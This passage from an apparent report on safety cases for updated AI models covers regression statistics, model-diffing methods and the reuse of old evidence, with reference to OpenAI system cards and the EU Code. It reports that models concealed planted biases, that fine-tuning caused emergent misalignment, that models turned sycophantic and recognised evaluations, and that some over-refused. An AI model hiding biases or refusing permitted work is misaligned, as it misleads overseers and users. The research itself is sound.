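The pharmacy would also need evidence about the sorting software, such as a test of 300 dosing questions with none sent to the wrong version. The two versions could still affect each other through the conversation. If the friendlier version wrote "three tablets" in an earlier answer, the old version would read it before answering the next question and might copy the style. To prevent this, the software would have to remove the friendlier version's messages before passing a dosing question to the old one.

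## Measure what changed between model versions

Retraining puts every claim about the model's behavior in doubt, so the team has to compare the two versions to find out which claims are now false. It can start with properties the safety case already names, such as the rate of overdose advice, and measure them by running the same questions on both versions. Behavioral differencing, which means finding where the two versions behave differently, including in ways nobody thought to test for, is harder.

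### Averages hide negative flips

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an update and 920 after it. Accuracy rises by two percentage points whether the update fixed 20 answers and broke none or fixed 50 and broke 30. A question that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers incorrectly is called a negative flip. In the second case there are 30 negative flips in 1,000 questions, a negative flip rate of 3 percent.

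Real updates can break far more than that. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They divided negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, so the example above would score 3.3 percent by their measure.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct before | Negative flips | Rate |
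|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school math | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MBPP, short programs | +15.0 | 186 | 24 | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH, harder math | +23.6 | 1,139 | 228 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH, harder math | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

Accuracy rose in every row. Some of the answers that flipped from right to wrong were probably lucky guesses by the old model, because on multiple-choice questions the flips were concentrated among answers in which it had little confidence. Luck explains the flips in math less well, and those in code even less well.

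Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal to predict which items flip, such as the new model's confidence or the shift in its token probabilities. No single signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They then sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, because it also discarded correct answers from the new model.

A safety team therefore needs the list of broken items as well as the count. If the pharmacy's update broke 30 answers and 25 of them were about children's medicines, the average would not show that the failures were concentrated there.

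### Test paired answers

To decide whether a change in accuracy is more than chance, a team can use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores the items on which the two versions agree and computes

(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (50 − 30)² ÷ 80 = 5.0.

If the update had no real effect on accuracy, fixes and breakages would be equally likely, and a value this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. Most researchers would call that a statistically significant improvement. An analyst who treated 900 and 920 as results from separate samples, forgetting that both versions answered the same questions, would get about 12 percent and conclude that nothing had changed. But the test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breakages, so an update can show a significant improvement and still introduce 30 new failures.

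*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to look only for damage. The adapted test calculates how likely the observed share of breakages would be if each flip had a 50% chance of being a breakage. One version of Llama 3.1 8B stored its record of earlier tokens at lower precision. Its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points across about 25,000 items, but the chance of such a result without real damage was about 1 in 60,000.

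The number of flips alone is a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again, 1.3 percent of items flipped, and moving it to different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. Another compressed version flipped almost as many items as the damaged one (8.7 percent against 9.0) but lost no accuracy. The pharmacy should run checkpoint 14 twice and compare the results before it interprets any flips, and it should repeat each broken item several times on both versions.

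Pooling results from many benchmarks can hide a decline on one of them. For a third compressed version, the pooled score fell by 0.11 points, well within chance (p = 0.21), but a statistical test that looked for the single worst benchmark gave p = 0.014.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving time by dropping items that rarely flip. In ten slightly randomized runs of one model, 5,604 of 12,032 items never changed. The remaining items still captured 86 to 89 percent of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Dropping items makes sense for compression, which changes the model only slightly. After retraining, however, a safety team may particularly want to see items that the old model never got wrong.

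### Finding no difference is not showing equivalence

Suppose the old chatbot fails 4 of 200 safety questions and the new one fails 8 of 200 different questions. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from about −1.3 to +5.3 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a rise from 2 percent to more than 7 percent. A result of "no significant difference" here mainly shows that the test was too small.

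*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the usual remedy. Before running the test, the team sets a margin, the largest worsening it would accept. It claims non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of that margin. With a one-point margin, the chatbot above fails because 5.3 is far beyond it. If both versions had a true failure rate of 2 percent, the team would need about 3,100 questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

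The choice of rule matters a great deal when the new model is in fact worse. Let d be the measured change in score (negative if the new model is worse), ε the margin, σ the standard error and z a constant that sets the level of confidence. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) contrasts two release rules:

- No detected harm: release if d + zσ ≥ −ε.
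- Non-inferiority: release if d − zσ ≥ −ε.

The first rule releases the new model when the evidence is inconclusive, and the second doesn't. In the paper's example, the true loss is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The first rule releases this model about 56 percent of the time, and the second less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Choosing a margin takes judgment, because the right width depends on the claim. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses two percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One scaffold in that study had a statistically significant effect that was still inside the margin, so a real change can be too small to matter. Two points would be far too wide for the pharmacy's main claim, because overdose advice could rise from 1 answer in 1,000 to 21 in 1,000. The margin for that claim can be no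 wider than the gap between the old rate and the limit.

Most safety cases involve many categories of question, which leads to false alarms. If the pharmacy tests 40 categories at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, it should expect about two false alarms, and it has an 87 percent chance of at least one (if the categories are independent). A strict correction is to require p below 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.00125, in each category. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025 and so on, then accepts as real changes all the results up to the last one that passes. This keeps the expected share of false findings among those accepted at or below 5 percent.

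Both corrections make harm harder to detect, so under the "no detected harm" rule, a team can make its update easier to release by adding categories and correcting for them. Requiring non-inferiority in every category avoids this problem but would block too many sound updates. If a sound update has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 40 independent categories, it has about one chance in 7,500 of passing them all. It is more practical to pick the few categories that the main claims depend on, choose sample sizes large enough to test those, and use the others only to decide where to investigate further.

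### Compare the models' internals

These methods all need a question for each property, and nobody had written one about tablets. One way to find unplanned changes is to look inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers try to break the activations down into features, which are directions that tend to be active for a recognizable topic or behavior, such as refusing a request.

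A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activations.
2. The crosscoder describes each pair of activations with a few features from a large dictionary.
3. It rebuilds each model's activations from those features, using a separate direction for each model.
4. Training reduces the error in both reconstructions.

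The researchers then compare how long each feature's direction is in the two models:

share for model A = length in A ÷ (length in A + length in B).

A share near 0.5 means that the models have the feature in common, and a share near 1 means that it's exclusive to A.

Crosscoder training favors features common to both models, because each one helps reconstruct the activations of both. Features exclusive to one model, which are the ones a safety team wants, appear late or not at all, and some of those that do appear are artifacts. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B that produced thousands of apparently chat-only features, most of which were present in both models. The training penalty had shrunk one model's direction to zero or split one common feature into two. A different penalty, which limits the number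 of active features regardless of their strength, removed these artifacts.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Model B's reconstruction can't use A's features, so training doesn't push those features to become shared. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also usually raised more false alarms.

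The researchers applied the method to two pairs of models. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained, they found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Earlier work had led them to expect the political features, but the copyright feature was new to them.

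To check that a feature affects behavior, the researchers steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, during generation. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning up the party feature made it produce propaganda, and turning the feature down made it answer more truthfully. The same feature had almost no effect in Llama. Turning up the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to copy.

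These examples are successes, but Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of the features their method labels exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. They recommend using it for screening and checking every finding afterward. Results also depend on chance in training. The party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in two or three. Even a truly exclusive feature shows only that the other model represents the idea differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can make an old feature look new by rotating its direction.

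The method has a more basic problem with most updates. In preliminary experiments, it worked poorly for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison the pharmacy needs. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a simpler technique that may suit that case better, which is to train the dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Features learned this way accounted for 88 percent of the gap between the models' token probabilities, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder.

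### Compare the scores of individual tokens

A later method needs much less access. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions over ordinary web text and subtract:

difference = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original.

One way to compare two versions of a model is to record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then list the tokens that appear most often in those records. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are enough. This should work because training affects a model's scores even on unrelated text, so a model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere.

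They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 biases and then to conceal them. One bias was a belief that AI graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong. "Chocolate" came eighth on the list, and the list as a whole pointed to at least a third of the biases. The results depended on the choice of text. For example, a bias about color words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual passages.

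The pharmacy owns its model's weights and could do this in an afternoon. After the friendlier fine-tuning, the word "tablets" might well appear near the top of the list, but an engineer would still have to realize why that matters.

Goodfire's *model diff amplification* uses the same subtraction to make rare behavior common. The method picks each token from exaggerated scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

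If a token's score rose from 2.0 to 2.5 and α is 10, the amplified score is 7.5. A behavior that would appear once in many thousands of answers may then appear once in a handful. The amplified rate isn't the real rate, so it can't support or refute a numerical claim. Kocher and colleagues also point out that the text can lose coherence before a faint behavior emerges.

### Have language models describe the differences

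*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers, which are all that customers of a rented model can see. Both methods start from two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists how the two answers to each prompt differ, software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the second, a separate model reads all the answers, and the researchers look for features in its activations that appear more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

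They scored the hypotheses with five measures. Two come from 500 fresh prompts:

- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behavior appears.
- Accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model.

Language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. The fifth measure was the share of hypotheses that held up on the data they came from.

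The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler one gave more abstract descriptions, such as "uses tables to present organized information" where the other counted pipe and hyphen characters. More of its hypotheses also usually held up. Both methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

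A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice shows why frequency needs to be measured separately from accuracy. The hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of prompts, so a team that ranked findings by frequency would have put it near the bottom. Only the simpler method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

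Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) put more effort into weeding out false findings in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. A language model reads 20 pairs of answers on one topic and proposes a difference. A second language model, without labels showing which model wrote each answer, then tries to use that description to tell the two models' answers apart on prompts that weren't shown to the first. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. The process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

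One of their cases should worry anyone who relies on small edits. They changed ten facts in a Llama model, including one involving Tirana, Albania's capital, by editing its weights directly, a technique meant to leave everything else unchanged. A conventional yes-or-no test of the model's attitudes showed almost no shift, but in free text the edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

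Their results also depended heavily on the questions. For another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the method confirmed no differences on 135 topics about personality and values. On 50 groups of prompts about people and other entities, it confirmed about ten differences, mostly vaguer and less accurate answers.

### Let an agent choose the questions

A fixed set of prompts may never trigger the behavior that changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers therefore built "diffing agents", described in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Each agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, reads up to five answers per prompt from each model, and decides what to try next, for at most ten turns. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until strong evidence shows otherwise, and to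 report nothing if its ideas fail.

The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, from different starting prompts, and got nearly 50 findings. A language model picked the three most interesting. Many were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. Others bear directly on safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock sentence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied.

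When given two copies of the same model, the agent rarely reported a difference. The researchers also planted behaviors that appeared only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at identifying the change than the condition that triggered it. In one trial, a model changed its Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent reported the new indentation but not the condition. An agent that could see only the altered model did worse on subtle changes, so comparing the two models helps.

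The agent's clearest failure involved a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume that the user is a woman. The agent found shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, and the differences that the researchers spot-checked seemed real, but it never found the assumption about gender. The researchers attribute this to the test model, whose training had also caused many changes that were easier to notice. That is a fair defense of the agent, but ordinary updates also cause many obvious changes, and a dangerous change may not be among them. Kempf and colleagues' two methods missed the same assumption because it rarely appeared in answers to their prompts.

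### Which method to use

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | False findings | Rare behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Answers | Running and grading every question on both versions | Few, at a rate the team chooses | Misses anything without a question |
| Crosscoders | Activations | Training on about 100 million pairs of activations, then checking features by hand | Many | May catch a tendency before it shows in answers, but results vary between runs |
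| Token scores | Scores for every token, and the same division of text into tokens | Two passes over a small body of text | Some unrelated words on the list | Can pick up behaviors that answers seldom show; missed many of 52 planted biases |
| Descriptions by language models | Answers | About nine cents per hypothesis in one version | Few, if tested on fresh prompts | Misses what the prompts don't bring out |
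| Diffing agents | Answers | Dozens of runs, each with many calls to both models | Few on identical models | Can hunt for triggers, but often misjudges them |

Token scores and descriptions written by a language model would be a good starting point for the pharmacy because they require few resources and fail in different ways. A company that rents its model can use only methods that work from the model's answers.

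These methods have begun to appear around releases. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used internal comparisons in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognize evaluations during training. Kocher and colleagues cite a section of the same card on amplified token scores. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that such a comparison could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, but nobody has shown that it would. Kempf and colleagues say that methods based on answers alone aren't well enough tested to serve as a safety audit by themselves. For now, a finding is a good reason to delay a release and run a proper test, but an empty report is only a weak reason to go ahead.

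### Match each difference to the argument

A list of differences helps a safety case only once someone works out which claims the differences affect. The first step is to turn each finding into something countable. Pope and colleagues warn that their hypotheses tend to bundle several traits, because a bundle makes the two models easier to tell apart. For example, "warmer, longer and less precise about quantities" is three findings, and only the last threatens the filter.

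The engineer then looks up each finding in the trace record to see which links are sensitive to it. Some invented findings for checkpoint 15 might lead to these steps:

| Difference found | Element affected | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Often writes doses in tablets | The milligram assumption, and through it the claim about the filter | Count dose formats in 200 answers and retest the filter on the new wording |
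| Answers are twice as long | The report on the 3,000 questions, if the judge model handles long answers badly | Have people label a sample of the new answers |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist less often | None | Decide whether the argument needs a new claim |
| Uses more exclamation marks | None | Record why no claim depends on this |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. A difference that matches no claim may be harmless, or it may reveal a behavior so reliable in the old model that nobody thought to write it down. Someone who knows how customers use the product should review every such difference.

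The engineer also shouldn't assume that a change is limited to the reported conditions. If an agent reports that the model writes "tablets" in answers about children's medicines, the change may well extend to answers about adults' medicines, so the check should cover both.

The search may find nothing because nothing changed, because the prompts never triggered the change, or because the method failed to detect it in the outputs. A behavior that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 prompts. If it does appear, it will probably appear only once or twice, too rarely for a method that looks for recurring patterns. A behavior with an unusual trigger may not appear even in a million prompts.

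The team can partly measure what its search misses by planting changes of its own. Pope and colleagues recovered all 36 of the personalities they planted, but those affected nearly every topic. A harder test would have the chatbot switch to tablets only for one brand of cough syrup. If the search finds eight of ten such changes, the pharmacy has some idea of how often the search would miss a change of that kind, but not of how often it would miss changes whose triggers nobody thought to plant.

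## Decide which old evidence still counts

After comparing checkpoints 14 and 15, the pharmacy has a list of differences and a safety case full of evidence about checkpoint 14. For each test, study and review, the team has to decide whether to repeat it or argue that the old result still applies.

### Two starting points

Under presumed invalidation, evidence about the old model doesn't count as evidence about the new one until someone shows that it still applies. Under justified reuse, a team keeps old evidence by stating an argument that it still applies. A team can follow both rules, because presumed invalidation applies only when nobody has made such an argument. People disagree about how readily to accept these arguments.

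It makes sense to be strict about keeping old evidence because engineers are poor at predicting what retraining will do. Few people would have guessed that training a model on bad car maintenance advice would lead it to recommend robbing a bank. The damage can also go unnoticed, as it did when the pharmacy's filter failed. Wrongly keeping old evidence can injure people, while an unnecessary test seems only to cost money.

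Unnecessary tests can also make a system less safe, because a team that has to rebuild its safety case at every update will update less often or test less carefully. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems with machine-learning components are safe, point out that leaving a system alone can be riskier than updating it, for example when it has a critical flaw.

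Reusing old evidence also frees time to look for new risks. For example, rerunning every release test would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But many old tests are automated and easy to rerun, and the people who judge whether two versions are similar often want the new one released. So it seems sensible to rerun whatever is easy to rerun, and to argue for reuse only when the evidence is hard to collect again, as with expert attacks on the model or studies with human participants.

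A rough formula for the value of repeating a test is

value = chance that the result has changed × chance that the test would reveal it × cost of the harm.

Suppose these are 1 percent, 80 percent and $2 million. Repeating the test is then worth about $16,000, so a $5,000 test is justified. If a quick check of similarity cut the chance of a change to 0.1 percent, the value would fall to $1,600 and the team could reasonably reuse the old result. Nobody knows the chance of a change precisely, and much of the disagreement between the two positions is about how large it is.

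### What a reuse argument must show

Suppose toxicologists spent three weeks trying to get checkpoint 14 to guide a novice through making a poison, and failed. The pharmacy would rather not pay for this again after a change of tone. Its argument for keeping the result might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the argument | What the pharmacy writes |
|---|---|
| Property | The model cannot guide a novice through making a poison |
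| Similarity relied on | Checkpoint 15 comes from checkpoint 14, and its 8,000 training conversations changed the tone without adding chemistry |
| Margin | With checkpoint 14's help, novices completed 2 of 10 harmless practice steps; the pharmacy would worry at 5 |
| Screening test | Both versions answer 1,000 chemistry questions, with prompts that discourage refusals; the new score may be at most 3 points higher, allowing for chance |
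| What would defeat it | A larger rise, a new tool, chemistry in the training data, or a technique that gets more out of checkpoint 14 than the toxicologists did |

The property has to be specific because one study can support several claims, and only some of them may still hold after the update. The toxicologists might also have reported that checkpoint 14 refused 97 percent of their requests, which describes a tendency rather than an ability. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the pharmacy should measure the refusal rate again even if it keeps the finding about ability.

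The screening test itself needs to be validated. If it gives nearly the same score to two earlier models that the toxicologists ranked far apart, passing it is very weak evidence that their findings still apply. Every updated model should be compared with checkpoint 14, the version the toxicologists studied, rather than with the previous version, because small differences accepted at each update add up.

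The last item in the table has nothing to do with the update. A better technique for drawing out dangerous knowledge would undermine the study even if the pharmacy had never retrained anything, so someone has to watch for such techniques after the team accepts the argument.

### Evidence of danger lasts longer than evidence of safety

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which roughly means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this but chose the designation as a precaution, activating extra safeguards.

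A designation like this holds up well after updates. The safeguards become unnecessary if retraining makes the model less capable, but they do no harm to safety, and they matter more if the model becomes more capable. An update can much more easily invalidate a verdict of "below the danger threshold", because the model may become capable enough to make it false while the extra safeguards are still off.

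Test scores have the same asymmetry. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more ability. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the true ability is too, but if it is below, the true ability could be on either side.

However, precaution can hinder legitimate users. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model, could do so, and that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. A developer that wants to remove such safeguards has to show that the model is below the threshold, and old evidence is a poor basis for that.

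Treating an updated model as dangerous also protects people only if the safeguards work on the new version. The July safeguards include classifiers that monitor Sol's activations as it generates an answer and can stop the answer partway. Retraining changes activations, so these classifiers might miss something in an updated model that they would have caught in the old one.

### What OpenAI reran in August 2026

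On August 6, 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The July versions of both models remained in Codex, the company's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. The August versions received the same designations as the July ones: High in biology and chemistry, High in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement.

| Area | New evidence | Evidence carried over or left out |
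|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, mental health and resistance to attacks | Tests of both August models | None |
| Biology, High level | Four tests, three of them above the threshold for each model | None |
| Biology, Critical level | Two tests, both below the threshold | A third test, last run in July |
| Cybersecurity | Tests of near-final checkpoints | The step from those checkpoints to the released models |
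| AI self-improvement | None specific to this risk | The July verdict |
| Safeguards | Tests of how the models themselves handle dangerous requests | July's evidence on the separate monitors |

The last row combines new and old evidence. OpenAI retested how the models themselves handle severe biological requests, and 95.4 percent of Sol's answers were acceptable, compared with 94.3 percent for the July version. But the August card refers readers to the July results for the performance of the monitors around the model. Reusing those results is reasonable if the monitors read text and the new models write much like the old ones, but neither condition is certain after retraining.

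#### The biology test that could not change the vote

The next level above High is Critical, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has three tests for it in biology:

- picking the one protein out of five that really binds to its target
- designing DNA that binds strongly to certain proteins
- predicting which variants of a virus's outer shell will package successfully

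At least two of the three tests have to exceed their thresholds. The first two had already come back below theirs, so the third could not change the outcome, and OpenAI skipped it.

This argument holds as long as the rule is right and the first two results are sound, whether or not the August model resembles the July one. But those results are lower bounds. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of rising above its threshold under better prompting, there would be a 19 percent chance of at least one doing so. If only one did, the skipped test would decide the outcome.

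The July version of Sol scored 0.529 on that test, below the threshold of 0.600. A score above 0.600 in August would not have changed the designation, but biologists would have wanted to know. The majority rule is also open to question, since a model that was superb at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other two might still be dangerous in the hands of an expert who needed only that one. The rule could be applied without the test, but skipping it left no August score for anyone following the trend or asking whether the rule is a good one.

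#### Similar intelligence, same verdict

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on the August models. It explained that Sol performed similarly to the July release on several intelligence evaluations, and that the July release was below High.

The argument assumes that general ability is a good proxy for the ability to speed up AI research. That is plausible, because research draws on general reasoning and coding, but training could improve a more specific skill, such as running long experiments without losing track, and barely change a general score. The argument also requires that the July model was far enough below the threshold that a small, unnoticed gain would not put the August model above it. Finally, the stated reason mentions only Sol. Luna is smaller, so readers can probably work out why the conclusion applies to it too, but a safety case should include that reasoning.

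Of the August omissions, the decision to skip self-improvement tests has the weakest support. It carries over a "below the threshold" verdict based on tests that measured something else, and an update can easily overturn that kind of verdict. Running even one short self-improvement test on both versions would have strengthened the case considerably.

#### Results from a checkpoint nobody uses

The August cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints that OpenAI considered representative. OpenAI added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the released models.

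"Designed to" describes the purpose of the training, which can also have unintended effects. Training on ordinary coding might help a model find vulnerabilities, and a last round of tuning for tone might make it refuse less. Still, a short final stage of training is less likely to change a model unexpectedly than all the changes between two releases, so this seems a fairly good inference. A quick test of the released models would strengthen it.

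Sol's near-final checkpoint scored 97.06 percent on a set of hacking challenges, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher. The result strongly supports the "High" rating, but it can't support the claim that both models are below Critical. For that claim, OpenAI relied on the models' similarity to the July versions.

Another set of tests simulates attacks on whole networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would pass about 56 percent of the time. Chance may therefore explain why GPT-5.3 Codex passed a scenario about evading a firewall, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed it and the August version of Sol failed it. The scoring also hides large gains, since a model whose success rate rose from 20 to 90 percent would almost certainly pass both before and after. The number of successful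 attempts would be much more informative for comparing a near-final checkpoint with a final one.

#### A regression that appeared only offline

The August update also produced two new results that conflict. OpenAI tests its models in long conversations with deliberately difficult simulated users and counts every answer that breaks its policies. On self-harm, Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. But in online experiments with the new model, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

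Both results could be correct. The simulated conversations come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. A weakness that appears only when someone in distress keeps pushing for an hour might hardly affect an average over all conversations. But a claim about self-harm is mainly meant to protect such people, so the average is a poor reason to dismiss the regression.

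The online experiments may also have been too small to show an increase in harmful answers. Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer to 20 of every million messages and the new one to 30, a 50 percent increase. If each model received a million messages, a gap at least this large would appear about 16 percent of the time even if the two were equally safe, so an analyst would report no significant increase.

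In July, OpenAI had used a method that falls between the two. It took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and graded the results. This predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, while disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. When the company checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. Because the conversations are real, the method is a good screening test for common problems. But every answer except the last comes from the old model, so it can miss problems that would develop over several turns with the new model, which the simulated users are meant to catch.

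The team should therefore keep both results in the safety case but apply them to different claims. The online experiments partly support a claim about typical conversations. The claim about determined or vulnerable users has lost some of its support, so the team needs to either repair it or state the level of harm in live use at which the company would withdraw the model.

### Evidence from a different setting

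For GPT-5's "pro" setting, OpenAI relied on safety results from the same model in its ordinary reasoning setting, rather than from an earlier version. Pro does more computing in parallel before it answers. OpenAI judged the ordinary setting's results to be "strong proxies" and did not repeat the tests for pro.

This argument is stronger than any comparison across retraining because the weights are identical. It could still fail, depending on how the setting turns parallel work into one answer. For example, if a model writes eight drafts, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, and picks one at random, the rate of violations stays at 1 percent. If it always picks the draft that complies most fully with the request, and that is the one that breaks the rule, the rate rises to almost 8 percent. If it checks the drafts for violations before choosing, the rate falls below 1 percent. Testing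 a few hundred difficult prompts in the pro setting would show whether the rate rises or falls.

Old results are even worse proxies for what the pro setting can do, because its extra computing is meant to solve harder problems. For this reason, OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning effort in August 2026. It measured safe behavior at the lowest effort, which covers the vast majority of use, so subscribers who raise the effort are also relying on a proxy.

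### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Instead of defending each old result, a team can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Lee and colleagues proposed a pattern for this in January 2026, intended for systems that change continually. The top claim is that the system is still acceptably safe after the update, and it has four supports:

- The team followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes.
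- The new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks.
- Safety indicators from live use stay within limits that the team set in advance.
- The records show that somebody checked and approved the updated safety case.

The second support is too easy to satisfy, because a small test can miss a real decline. Lee and colleagues use a stricter standard, non-inferiority, in another of their patterns.

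Their case study shows how much depends on the margin. An AI system replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8 percent for a person paired with the AI and 3.0 percent for two people, a difference of less than one bid. But the limit for accepting the new arrangement was 5 percent, two-thirds higher than the human rate, so a noticeably worse process could have passed as "no worse".

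A test that shows the new version matches the old one can also miss faults they share. If checkpoint 14 gave overdose advice too often and the test was too easy to show it, checkpoint 15 could match its score and be just as dangerous. A good record in use is hard to transfer to a new version for a related reason. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a developer infers that an updated model is safe because its two predecessors ran safely for over a year and it matches or beats them on safety benchmarks. This inference holds only if the benchmarks measure whatever kept the predecessors safe. The pharmacy's checkpoint 14 was safe partly because it wrote doses in milligrams, and no benchmark measured that.

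Bloomfield and colleagues had doubts about this kind of evidence in 2021. In their templates, they put changes to machine-learning components in a separate branch of the argument and assume that ordinary engineering procedures can handle the rest. After retraining, they expect regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. But they warn that such tests may not be enough to remove the doubt, so their example diagram still shows it as an "undercutting defeater", a reason to distrust the support for a claim rather than evidence that the claim is false.

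Keeping a doubt in a safety case is more honest than deleting it because the tests passed, and it shows the team what further evidence to collect. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing the change to a limited number of systems first, since its full impact may be hard to work out beforehand. If the pharmacy had given checkpoint 15 to 5 percent of its customers, it would probably have seen "three tablets" on the first day, provided someone was checking how the chatbot wrote doses. A phased release leaves several versions in operation at once, so for vehicles on the same road, the team also has to show that the versions interact safely.

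### The European Code's conditions for relying on a similar model

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who follow it need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but they accept the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment.

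The Code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and between single versions, so a family name like "GPT-5.6" would not be enough. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
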